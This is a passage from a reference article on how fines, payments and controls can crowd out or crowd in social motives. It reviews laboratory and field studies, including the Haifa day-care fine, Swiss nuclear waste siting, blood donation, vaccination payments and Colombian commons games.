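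For a given sum sent, the trustees returned less when the investor threatened a fine and more when he could have threatened one but chose not to. With purely selfish trustees, who would return nothing unless threatened, a fine could only have helped the investor. Only a third of the investors chose not to threaten a fine, and they earned 50 per cent more than the rest.

Investors chose for themselves whether to threaten a fine, and those who gave it up may also have sent more money or asked for less of it back. An investor who threatened a fine would therefore not necessarily have earned 50 per cent more by dropping it. The threat cost investors more when they demanded a large share of the joint gains, because trustees reacted worst in those cases. Comparing trustees who had received equal sums gives better evidence, because it removes the difference in the amount sent.

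Fehr and John List found a similar pattern among 126 Costa Rican chief executives and 76 students. Joint earnings were highest when investors could use a fine but did not, and lowest when they did.

Fehr and Rockenbach think that an investor signals trust by sending a large sum, and that threatening a fine contradicts that signal. If this "bad news" fully explains the effect, a fine that the investor did not choose should not reduce what trustees return. Daniel Houser and colleagues tested this with 532 American students. In some games the investor chose whether to threaten a fine, and in others the researchers imposed the threat. When the investor asked for a lot relative to the size of the fine, the threat reduced what trustees returned, whether or not the investor had chosen it. Houser's team concluded that trustees treated the fine as the price of keeping the money.

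The other player's intentions do matter in some games. In an experiment by Georg Borges and Bernd Irlenbusch, some sellers volunteered to let buyers withdraw from a purchase, at a cost to the seller. Buyers treated these sellers more considerately than sellers whom the experimenters required to do so. People may thus reward voluntary kindness, while a fine can do damage even when the person who benefits from it didn't ask for it.

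An incentive can also affect what others infer about the person who receives it. Bénabou and Tirole's model of reputation predicts that payment discourages good deeds mainly when other people are watching. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier found support for this model in an experiment where 161 American students did a task that earned money for charity. Paying the students as well increased their effort when their choices were private, but substantially reduced it when their choices were public and the charity was a good cause.

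### Incentives as cues

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use "framing" to describe how an incentive gives people a cue about the situation they are in, and "moral disengagement" for cases where that cue leads people to set ethical considerations aside. Their main example comes from a team of anthropologists and economists who ran games in fifteen societies, including hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, the Arctic and Africa, workers in Accra and American students.

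In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker, who can spend money to fine a dictator whose division she dislikes. Onlookers imposed a fine in 30 per cent of cases. The risk of a fine gave dictators a reason to give more, but they gave significantly more in only two of the fifteen societies and significantly less in four. In Accra, onlookers fined 41 per cent of the dictators, who nevertheless gave 30 per cent less than in the game without fines.

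The team also found that, in the plain dictator game, Christians and Muslims gave 23 per cent more than people who belonged to no world religion. When fines were possible, the estimated effect of religion fell to 7 per cent of its former size, or less than 2 per cent of giving, and the team could not distinguish it from zero. Economic need became more important. Having more children, at a given level of income and wealth, reduced giving about ten times as much as in the plain game. The possibility of a fine seems to have shifted dictators' attention from their religious duties to what they could afford.

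The order of the games could also explain the result. Everyone played the dictator game first, then a bargaining game, then the game with fines. By the third game, a devout player may have felt that she had already done her duty, or may have learned something from the first two. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed some people to play the game with fines first.

James Heyman and Ariely compared separate groups, which avoids the problem of order. They asked American students to do a computer task or solve puzzles for nothing, for cash, for sweets, or for sweets whose price the experimenters mentioned. Students given a small amount of cash worked less hard than those given nothing. A small quantity of sweets had no such effect, but mentioning their price reduced effort just as cash did. Since the reward was still sweets, the mention of money must have made the difference.

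Changing only the name of a game can change how people play it. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that players made less generous offers when a bargaining game was called an exchange between buyers and sellers. The label did not necessarily change their preferences. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found that in some games a label affects what players expect others to do, and someone who expects selfishness may cooperate less even though her own preferences are the same.

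Jian Li and colleagues scanned trustees' brains while they decided how much to return. The threat of a sanction lowered activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that was more active in trustees who returned more. It raised activity in the parietal cortex, which researchers associate with weighing costs and benefits. Li's team inferred that threats shift people towards self-interested calculation. This fits the framing account, but both regions have many functions, so their activity cannot establish a trustee's motive.

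### The hidden costs of control

People may also resist an incentive because they dislike having someone else decide for them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), each agent received 120 points and chose how many to give to another player, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum, which the experimenters set at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the treatment, or leave the choice to the agent. A selfish agent would give only what was required, so a principal who expects selfishness should always require the minimum.

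Most agents gave less when the principal required a minimum. Fewer than a third of principals imposed the low or the medium minimum. On average, those who imposed the low one earned half as much as those who imposed none, and those who imposed the medium one earned a third less. A low minimum provoked agents while securing very little from them. Because a higher one forced resentful agents to contribute more, the principal's earnings did not decline steadily as the minimum rose.

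Most of the agents who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The principals who imposed it did expect substantially less of them. More than half of the agents then gave no more than the minimum, which confirmed the principals' low expectations. The same group of people could therefore settle into either a trusting or a distrustful arrangement, and whichever they settled into would seem justified to them.

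This makes it hard to say how much of the reaction is a dislike of control and how much is a response to learning something bad about the principal. In later experiments, the hidden cost of control disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. A shared rule restricts the agent's choice as much as a one-sided rule does, but it doesn't single the agent out as untrustworthy. The agent's reaction to being distrusted therefore probably accounts for much of the original effect.

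Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the low and medium treatments four times, with 476 students in all. They confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits, so in the terms used here they generally found crowding-out without strong crowding-out. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) later compared the game in the laboratory and over the internet, and control worked significantly better online. A manager who imposes a minimum standard therefore has good reason to expect some resentment, but the original experiment is a poor guide to whether the standard's benefits will outweigh its hidden costs.

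### When a small payment is worse than none

Comparing small payments with larger ones and with none can reveal categorical crowding. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions from an IQ test. All received a fixed fee for coming. Some also earned a tenth of a shekel, one shekel or three shekels for each correct answer. Students with no extra payment answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel answered 23.1, and those who earned one or three shekels answered 34.7 and 34.1, respectively.

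Gneezy and Rustichini also sent 180 pupils from door to door in pairs to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Those promised 1 per cent of the takings, paid from a separate fund, collected 154, and those promised 10 per cent collected 219. The larger payment recovered most of the loss. The title's advice to pay enough therefore rests on the test, which hardly involved a social motive. The charity experiment does not show how much would have been enough for the collectors.

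Other experiments also found that small incentives did worse than none. Heyman and Ariely asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made them much less willing than no payment, while a moderate one made them more willing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, using the method they applied to Irlenbusch and Ruchala's bonuses, estimate that the mere presence of payment reduced willingness by 27 per cent. In Gneezy's game with 400 American students, one player made an offer and another could reward or fine him for it. Offers were lowest when the rewards or fines were small, higher when there were none, and highest when they were large.

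A drop like this does not show why small payments fail. A tenth of a shekel may make the test feel like a job, or the student may take it as a sign that the experimenters hardly care whether he gets the answer right.

### What fifty experiments add up to

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collected every economic experiment they could find that allowed a test of separability. Their fifty studies cover more than a hundred groups of participants in 36 countries and over 26,000 people. Framing may have been at work in 49 per cent of the studies, bad news in 29 per cent and control aversion in 25 per cent. In another 18 per cent, incentives may have affected how people learn preferences, because the effect lasted after the incentive had gone. Crowding-in appeared in 31 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 because many studies fit several descriptions. (They also correspond to whole numbers of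 studies only if there were 51 of them, so the survey seems to have counted one paper twice.)

The total number of participants makes the evidence look broader than it is, because more than 11,000 of them took part in a single study of Swiss students' donations to two funds. Most of the laboratory experiments had between 70 and 550 participants.

The percentages are also a poor guide to how often incentives crowd out motives in ordinary life, because economists choose these games to bring out social preferences. Researchers may find it easier to publish a study in which an incentive backfires than one in which it works as expected. If so, a survey of available studies would overstate how often incentives backfire.

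The shares for the separate mechanisms are even less reliable, because few of the experiments were designed to distinguish one mechanism from another, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes assigned the ambiguous cases to whichever seemed to fit best. That choice can matter a lot. Houser's study and Fehr and Rockenbach's used similar threats in similar games, yet the survey lists one mainly under framing and the other mainly under bad news.

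Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also could not say how large crowding-out typically is, because they had no measure comparable across games. Their survey counts studies, so an experiment in which control halves a principal's earnings carries the same weight as one in which control earns the principal slightly less than it would with a selfish agent. The repetitions by Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues suggest that this difference in size matters most for policy.

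## Field experiments with fines and payments

In a field experiment, researchers introduce a fine or a payment where people already collect their children, give blood or see a doctor, and they can keep observing what people do after the incentive ends. Participants in a laboratory game, by contrast, know they are being studied, and most go home within a couple of hours.

### Late parents in Haifa

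Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000) is the best-known field study of crowding-out. It followed ten private day-care centres in one part of Haifa during the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the contract with parents gave the closing time but did not mention lateness. If a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child, though few parents came after 4:30.

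For the first four weeks, the centres only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice of a 10-shekel fine per child for delays of ten minutes or more. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and all ten kept counting late pickups for another four weeks.

The late fine was ten shekels, about $2.70. By comparison, parents paid 1,400 shekels a month for each child, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. The owner added the late fines to the monthly bill and kept them, so the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra.

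The averages below come from the counts that Gneezy and Rustichini published for each centre.

| Late pickups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The six centres had 202 children in total. If every child attended five days a week, parents were late for about one pickup in twenty before the fine and one in ten while it lasted. This doubling understates how much the fine reduced parents' motivation to be on time. The fine made lateness more expensive, so if it had left parents' other motives unchanged, as separability assumes, the average should have fallen below 8 late pickups per centre per week.

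Ten centres is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. Lateness rose more in every one of the six centres with a fine than in any of the four without. If the fine had had no effect, a random draw would have put the six largest increases in the group with the fine only once in 210 times. (Gneezy and Rustichini began with twelve centres and left out two whose records were incomplete, which weakens this calculation somewhat.)

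The increase was gradual. In the first week of the fine, lateness fell slightly in the six centres, but it also fell in the other four. Lateness in the six centres then rose every week, reaching about 20 late pickups per centre in the ninth week of the study.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations, one of which is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents did not know what a manager would do about a family that was often late. She might expel the child, so they limited their lateness to avoid finding out. The small fine showed parents that she probably had nothing worse in mind. They tested this over a few weeks, and they still knew it after the fine was removed.

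Another explanation is that the fine changed which social norm parents followed. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they should not take advantage of that. Once there was a charge, they may have seen the wait as a service they could buy as often as they liked. This would explain why late pickups increased, but not why they stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini explain this with a third norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", but concede that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

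They also mention that a teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for a second. Lateness is therefore less inconsiderate when other parents are late too, and the fine may have shifted the centres from punctuality to a pattern of lateness that sustained itself. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right, and only the one based on norms clearly involves a change in motives.

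### Later studies of late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their day-care study in ten centres over 18 weeks and reported the results in an unpublished note, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). As before, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels. This time the managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein telephone them with questions about the study. In the six centres, lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended, while in the other four it stayed constant under the fine. The second increase was statistically significant, unlike in 1998.

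The second study therefore confirms the main result, but it comes from the same researchers. The note reporting it is only a few pages long, gives two different weeks for the start of the fine, and describes a fuller analysis as forthcoming.

In the note's data on individual families, those who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness most. If the fine mainly destroyed a sense of obligation, one would expect a larger increase among punctual families, who presumably had more of that sense to lose. But punctual families may also have had less use for an extra half hour, so they could have lost all sense of obligation without arriving any later.

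In *Is a fine still a price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tried to reproduce the Haifa result with online surveys. They recruited people through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and described to them a day-care centre like those in Haifa. Respondents said how they would behave before, during and after one of two fines or a measure that appealed to social norms. In a second survey, the researchers asked similar questions about reporting income for tax.

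In both surveys, people said they would commit less misconduct if there were a fine, and they expected others to react the same way. The fines barely changed how much weight people gave to social reasons, but the appeal to norms did change it. Once the fine ended, respondents went back to their original answers.

This survey is weak evidence against the original finding. Almost anyone who imagines a fine will predict that it deters lateness, but real parents in Haifa came late more often once they faced one. Those parents also took several weeks to change their habits, and survey respondents have no chance to learn that nothing worse than a fine will happen. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a survey is not a field experiment. Their results are stronger evidence against the popular lesson drawn from Haifa, that people generally treat fines as prices. If that way of thinking were common,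 respondents should have mentioned it when they explained their reasons.

A real fine in a French town later had the opposite result. In January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) estimate that late pickups fell by about 40 per cent, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

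The fine differed from Haifa's in almost every respect. It ranged from 1 euro per quarter-hour for the poorest families to 10 euros for the richest. A couple who both earned the minimum wage would have paid 12 euros for an hour's delay, more than either earned in an hour. The town could also exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late, but did not say exactly when it would. A working group that included parents and staff had spent a year designing the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff.

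With so many differences, nobody can say which mattered. There was also no comparison group. The 2012 figure is extrapolated from the 11 centres with usable records. In those centres, the January-to-May total of late pickups fell from 271 to 157, so the decline is not just due to the extrapolation. But from 2013 the centres also made late parents sign a register, which may have embarrassed some into punctuality regardless of the fine. In Asnières, a fine for late parents accompanied a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of the improvement the fine caused.

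### A nuclear waste site in Switzerland

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village under consideration for a nuclear waste repository, whether they would accept it, then asked them again with the government compensating every resident. Acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent among 305 residents. In a second survey, of 206 people, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent, according to the Solving for Pattern blog post *Crowding-out* (2013).

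Some residents might have refused in the hope of a better offer. To test this, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee offered different amounts to different people, and the amount made no significant difference. They then raised the offer to those who had refused, up to $8,700 a year, and only one person changed his mind. A generous offer might also have suggested that the repository was more dangerous, but when asked, few people said they took it that way. These results make both explanations less likely, although people may not know, or admit, what an offer made them think.

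The answers were not binding, so a resident who turned down money in an interview gave up nothing and could feel principled about refusing. Asking the same person both questions makes this problem worse, because the second question gives her a chance to show that her first answer did not depend on money.

The village later voted on a real offer. In 1994 the company planning the repository agreed to pay Wolfenschiessen 3.5 million francs a year for forty years, and voters approved the agreement, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63 per cent voted to host the company. This is more than twice the share of survey respondents who had accepted the repository with compensation, and higher than the share who had accepted it without.

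The survey, in which three quarters of residents rejected a compensated repository, was a poor forecast of the vote, although it had offered the money to individuals and the plan put to the vote would have paid the village. The vote does not show that money helped, because nobody voted on the same plan without it. The repository was never built, because the canton of Nidwalden, which had to grant the concession, voted against it by 52.5 per cent in 1995. When the canton rejected a smaller test project some years later, NEI Magazine reported that the village was again in favour.

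Later surveys about unpopular infrastructure, which also measure stated choices, have produced conflicting results. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), a large randomized experiment in Germany, found that offering money to individuals reduced acceptance and offering it to their community had no effect. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found in a randomized choice experiment that economic incentives made people more willing to bear the costs of the nuclear power they benefited from.

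### Titmuss's claim and blood donation

Blood donation is a better test because researchers can observe whether people turn up. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would reduce the supply of blood and make it less safe, since people who needed the money would have a reason to hide an illness. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee observe that Solow and Arrow, who doubted that payment would reduce the supply, both assumed separability.

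Almost nobody tested the claim for more than thirty years. The first proper experiment was Mellström and Johannesson's *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*. They invited 262 students in Gothenburg who had not given blood in the past five years to take the health examination that Sweden requires of new donors. One group was offered no payment, a second was offered 50 kronor (about $7) for taking the examination, and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

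| Share who agreed to the examination | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, or the same to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | about a third | about a third | about a third |

Among all the students, the drop from 43 to 33 per cent was not statistically significant. If the three groups were about the same size, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 24 percentage points to a rise of 4. The fall among women was significant in a simple comparison, but only at the 10 per cent level (p = 0.062) after adjusting for what they studied.

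Mellström and Johannesson did not predict a difference between the sexes, and they acknowledge that their sample was too small to test for one properly. Researchers who look at subgroups after the fact will sometimes find a large effect by chance. Popular accounts that say payment halves the supply of blood from women rely on 153 students, divided among three groups, who agreed to a medical check-up. The check-up is a reasonable measure, since most of the people examined at the same sessions were from the experiment, and 78 per cent of those who passed gave blood within a year.

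The charity option is the most informative part of the design. Any student in the second group could have taken the 50 kronor and given it to charity afterwards, so someone who cared only about the consequences should have seen little difference between the two offers. But ticking the charity box showed that a student was not doing it for the money, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's account of reputation. The students filled in their forms privately, but everyone could see who had said yes, because those who refused left the room and those who agreed took a bus to the hospital.

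Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim later conducted the largest field studies, working with the American Red Cross. *Will There Be Blood?* (2012) analyzed nearly 14,000 blood drives and a field experiment. Rewards attracted more donors, and more valuable rewards had a larger effect. The share of people the Red Cross had to turn away as ineligible did not rise, which is evidence against Titmuss's second claim.

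Much of the increase, however, came from people who would otherwise have given blood at a nearby drive without rewards. Counting only donations at the drives with rewards would therefore overstate the gain in the total blood supply.

In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the same three economists reported an experiment in which the Red Cross offered gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. All three values increased donations, and the larger ones increased them more. Some people gave sooner than they otherwise would have, and some went to a different drive, but the offers had no lasting effect. Donors who had been offered a gift card did not become less willing to give without one, so the reward had not permanently damaged their motivation.

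*Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013) collected the field evidence from other studies. Of 19 rewards, 18 increased donations and one, a free cholesterol test, had no effect.

Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011), a post on an economics blog, describes a study in which donors who received a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to give again. In contrast, Lepper and his colleagues found that a promised reward reduced children's interest in drawing, but a surprise reward did not. Perhaps adults who have done a good deed for free dislike learning afterward that someone has put a price on it.

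Titmuss's first claim therefore looks wrong as a general rule about rewards of this kind, though it may hold for some donors in some settings. Sweden did not allow payment for blood, so offering cash there departed from normal practice, while offering a gift card at an American blood drive may not have. The Red Cross also had records of past donors to draw on, whereas the Gothenburg students were deciding whether to become donors at all.

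### Paying people to get vaccinated

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and employers offered money for vaccination. People get vaccinated partly to protect others, and critics worried that payment would weaken this motive or make the vaccine seem dangerous.

In *Monetary Incentives Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (2021), Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues reported a randomized trial with 8,286 people in Sweden. They offered some participants 200 kronor, about $24, to get a first dose within 30 days. The offer raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, from 71.6 per cent. Messages that encouraged people to think about the benefits of vaccination increased their stated intentions to get vaccinated, but had little effect on whether they did. This gap between intentions and behaviour is another reason for caution about the day-care survey and the Swiss siting study, which measured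 only what people said.

Tom Chang and colleagues (2021) had less success in California. They recruited 2,701 members of a health plan for people on low incomes who were still unvaccinated months after the vaccine became widely available. Offers of $10 or $50 did not increase vaccination overall, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but a small increase. The offers seem to have reduced vaccination among people over 40 and supporters of Donald Trump.

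The two trials are compatible. In Sweden the offer reached people around the time they became eligible, and many had nothing against the vaccine and only needed a reason to book an appointment. The Californians had already turned down a free vaccine for months. Someone with a firm objection is unlikely to drop it for $50, and may wonder why the health plan is now offering money. But the negative effects in California come from subgroups, so they call for the same caution as the result for women in Gothenburg.

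Florian Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues then tested whether the Swedish payments had caused harm that the first trial could not detect. In *Financial Incentives for Vaccination Do Not Have Negative Unintended Consequences* (2023), they linked the participants to national vaccination records and surveyed them. People offered money for the first dose were no less likely to get later doses without payment. They also scored no lower on the survey's measures of morality and trust, and were no more worried about safety. The study was precise enough to rule out even small harmful effects.

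This is the most direct field evidence on whether a payment permanently changes preferences. However, it covers only one payment for one act, which may be too brief an experience to change how anyone sees vaccination. Paying people every year for a decade could have a different effect.

*Incentives to Vaccinate* (2024), by much of the same team, reports another vaccination experiment. A guaranteed payment of $20 increased uptake by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run. It worked better than a lottery or a donation to charity, and did not reduce later vaccination. The smaller long-run effect suggests that some people had only brought forward a vaccination they would have got anyway, much as some American blood donors did with their donations.

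### How often payments backfire in the field

Nobody can say how often fines and payments crowd out motivation in general, because researchers do not choose which ones to study at random. A blood service tries rewards that it expects to work, and an economist looking for crowding-out studies places where she expects to find it. In the blood donation and vaccination trials described here, payment usually increased donation or vaccination, sometimes had no effect, and reduced it only in particular groups. The clearest case of strong crowding-out in actual behaviour is still the increase in late pickups after day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents.

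The advice to avoid small payments fits some of this evidence poorly. A $5 gift card increased donations at blood drives, while $50 did not increase vaccination among unvaccinated Californians. Other features of the Haifa fine may matter more than its size. It put a price on lateness, when arriving on time had previously been a matter of consideration for the teacher. It was the same for everyone, came without discussion, and seemed to establish the consequences of frequent lateness. A manager considering such a fine has good reason to worry about a backlash, much more than a hospital that wants to offer blood donors a gift card.

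All of this concerns strong crowding-out. Partial crowding-out may be more common, but most field trials can't detect it because they lack a separability benchmark, an estimate of the effect the incentive would have if it left other motives unchanged. The Swedish payment raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points, which could be its full direct effect or what remained of a larger one after partial crowding-out.

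Perino, Panzone and Swanson (2011), in *Crowding-in, crowding-out and over-crowding*, constructed such a benchmark in a supermarket. They studied shoppers who usually bought the more carbon-intensive variety of a product and made the cleaner variety cheaper. Some shoppers were told that the lower price was a subsidy meant to change what they bought, while others saw only a neutral price change. The explicit subsidy was less effective. Since the saving was the same, the difference is an estimate of how much motivation the subsidy crowded out. This estimate is valid only if the neutral price change did not affect shoppers' motives, which is more plausible for a supermarket discount than for most incentives. When a hospital pays people to give blood, for example, they can tell that it wants them to donate.

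## When incentives and laws strengthen social motives

The supermarket subsidy crowded out some of the shoppers' motivation. Incentives can also crowd motives in, although Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found this less often than crowding-out in the experiments they surveyed.

A penalty may strengthen a motive by marking an act as wrong to people who had not thought of it that way. A penalty from peers may also express their disapproval. Or it may reassure someone who is willing to cooperate but fears that others will take advantage of her. Shinada and Yamagishi tested this last possibility with students at Hokkaido University. They told some students that other players in a public goods game would be punished for not contributing. These students could not be punished themselves, so their own incentives were unchanged, yet they contributed more. Their preferences need not have changed either, since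 someone who was already willing to do her share if others did theirs will contribute more once she expects them to.

### Law as a statement of what people value

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that a punishment could serve as "a moral lesson" by attaching disgrace to an offence. Legal scholars now call this the expressive function of law, the effect a law has by stating what is approved or expected, apart from its penalties. Cass Sunstein argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that such statements can change social norms, which helps explain why people obey rules on litter or dog mess that the police hardly ever enforce. He also warned against supporting a law for its statement regardless of its consequences.

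Robert Cooter gave the idea an economic form in *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998). Suppose people will rebuke a smoker in a waiting room only if they expect others to back them up. Two situations are then stable, one in which people smoke and nobody objects, and one in which objections are so likely that nobody smokes. A ban can move a community from the first to the second by changing what people expect, even if no official collects a fine. Cooter thought law could also lead people to adopt a norm as their own when a reputation for keeping it benefits them.

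Bénabou and Tirole's *Laws and Norms* (2011) extends their earlier model of reputation. In a simple version, a person obeys a law if

v + y − c + μΔ ≥ 0.

Here v is her own motive for obeying, y is the penalty she avoids, c is what obeying costs her, and μ is how much she cares about her reputation. Δ is the difference between the motives that observers attribute to people who obey and to people who don't. It is smallest at intermediate levels of obedience. It is larger when almost everyone obeys, because disobeying then brings serious stigma, even though obeying earns little credit. It is also larger when almost nobody obeys, because obeying is then admirable, even though disobeying is unremarkable.

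The following figures are an illustration calculated for this reference. Suppose people's motives follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and μ is 0.5. If 90 per cent obey, the average motive is 1.76 below the overall mean among those who disobey and 0.20 above it among those who obey, so the difference, Δ, is 1.95 before rounding. If half obey, Δ is only 1.60. Raising the fine slightly has an extra effect when most people already obey, because each new person who complies makes disobedience look worse. At 90 per cent compliance, the increase lowers the motivation a person needs to obey by 37 per cent more than it would if Δ stayed fixed. At 10 per cent compliance, the reduction is 21 per cent smaller than it would be with a fixed Δ, because wider compliance makes obeying less admirable. The same fine can therefore crowd in or crowd out motivation, depending on how common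 compliance is.

Bénabou and Tirole then suppose that lawmakers know more than any one citizen about what the community values. A new penalty can show that people regard an act as seriously harmful, so anyone who commits it should expect harsher judgement. But a heavy penalty can also suggest that few people would behave well without it, as in the earlier example of the tax authority whose threats reveal how common cheating is. Lawmakers should make incentives stronger or weaker than they otherwise would, depending on which message people are likely to receive.

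In this model people's values stay fixed and only their beliefs about one another change. A later section discusses whether real laws also change people's values. An experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder suggests that some effects of a law can outlast it. When they introduced a minimum wage into a laboratory labour market with 240 Swiss students, workers began to demand higher wages to accept a job. They still did so after the minimum was removed, apparently because it had changed what they thought was fair.

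### Fining Colombian villagers

Juan Camilo Cárdenas and his colleagues studied fines in Colombian villages where people depend on shared resources such as fish and water. *Institutions influence preferences* (Rodríguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas, 2007) describes a game in which 64 groups of five villagers took tokens from a common pool over 20 rounds. In each round, every player privately chose to take from one to eight tokens. If all five took one, each earned about 758 points, and if all five took eight, each earned 320. But whatever the others did, a player earned most by taking eight. *Social Norms and Behavior in the Local Commons* (Cárdenas, 2009) shows that a player who took three tokens instead of four gave up about 22 points, while the other four players gained 20 each.

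The groups played ten rounds without a rule. The researchers then told most groups that they would all do best if everyone took one token, and that a fine would discourage them from taking more. They imposed the fine on some groups and let others vote on it. In groups with the fine, they inspected one random player after each round and privately fined her 50 or 175 points for each token beyond the first.

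| Rule | Tokens a selfish player would take | Average taken |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 8 | 4.6 |
| Low fine | 6 | 2.7 |
| High fine | 1 | 2.3 |
| Fine proposed, but voted down | 8 | 3.7 |

The low fine curbed extraction almost as well as a fine three and a half times as large. It was far too small to explain such restraint if the villagers were selfish. But they were already holding back before anyone mentioned a fine, so the low fine counts as crowding-in only if it reduced extraction by more than its direct effect.

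Whether the low fine increased restraint depends on how one measures restraint. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, who use very similar figures from Cárdenas's *Norms from outside and from inside*, express it as a share of what a selfish player would take. By that measure, restraint in the table rises from about 43 per cent without a fine to 55 per cent with the low one, which they would count as crowding-in. Measured in tokens, restraint hardly changes. The villagers took 3.4 fewer tokens than a selfish player would without the fine and 3.3 fewer with it.

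Separability, as defined earlier, concerns whether effects add together, so tokens are the better measure. Given the payoffs, any player with a constant dislike of taking each extra token should take two fewer under the low fine, unless she is already near the minimum. The villagers took 1.9 fewer on average. Without a fine, their choices were spread almost evenly from one to eight, so if everyone had taken two fewer, or stopped at one, the average would have been about 2.9. The actual average was 2.7, so allowing for the minimum makes the case for crowding-in slightly stronger. On these figures, the effects of the low fine and the villagers' existing motives were roughly additive, and any crowding-in was small.

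The groups that voted the fine down provide better evidence of an expressive effect, because their members risked no money. Their extraction still fell sharply in the next round, then gradually returned to its old level. Hearing what they ought to do evidently made some difference. They may have felt a new obligation, or expected the others to follow the advice and wanted to do the same. Cárdenas reaches a similar conclusion from his wider set of experiments, in which people could respond to a regulator's stated rule even when breaking it carried no penalty.

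Rodríguez-Sickert and colleagues fitted a model in which players are selfish, cooperate regardless of what others do, or cooperate only as long as others do. They estimate that most selfish players became cooperative when the experimenter recommended taking one token, but fewer did when a fine enforced the recommendation. They call the first result a prescriptive effect and the second guilt relief. They argue that fining late parents at Haifa daycares could only relieve guilt, because parents already knew they should be on time.

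The model also suggests that even a small fine can help sustain cooperation by removing the need to retaliate. Without a fine, villagers who cooperated only if others did could retaliate against an overuser only by taking more themselves, and cooperation unravelled. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions about how often players choose at random and how they form expectations, since nobody observed a player's type directly.

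An earlier experiment in rural Colombia had the opposite result. Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis had villagers decide how much to take from an imaginary forest. Kranton recounts that a fine reduced extraction at first, but that extraction then rose well above its level before the fine, to the amount that was best for each individual. Villagers who could talk to one another and faced no fine took slightly less than before. According to a review of *The Moral Economy* in Boston Review, Bowles thinks the villagers came to see the fine as the price of breaking a norm. The two games differed in payoffs as well as rules, so comparing them cannot show why fines worked so much better in one than in the other.

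### Rules people choose and duties they hear about

If people resent a fine because someone else imposes it, they should respond better to one they have chosen. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld tested this with 102 Swiss students in a public goods game. A mild fine for not contributing had no significant effect when the experimenters imposed it, but groups that adopted the same fine by referendum contributed much more.

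However, groups that vote for a fine may differ from groups that reject it, and might have contributed more under any rule. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman addressed this problem in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. They then voted on whether to fine players who defected against a cooperator. A computer sometimes overrode the vote and chose the rule at random, so the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same rule, but for whom either the vote or the computer had decided it. The fine increased cooperation more when the vote decided it than when the computer did.

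Part of this effect may come from beliefs, since a player who learns that her group has voted for a fine also learns that the others probably want to cooperate. But a vote doesn't always help. In the Colombian game with tokens, villagers extracted about as much when they had voted for the fine as when the experimenters had imposed it. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest difference, but perhaps the researchers' explanation of the fine had already had the same effect as a vote.

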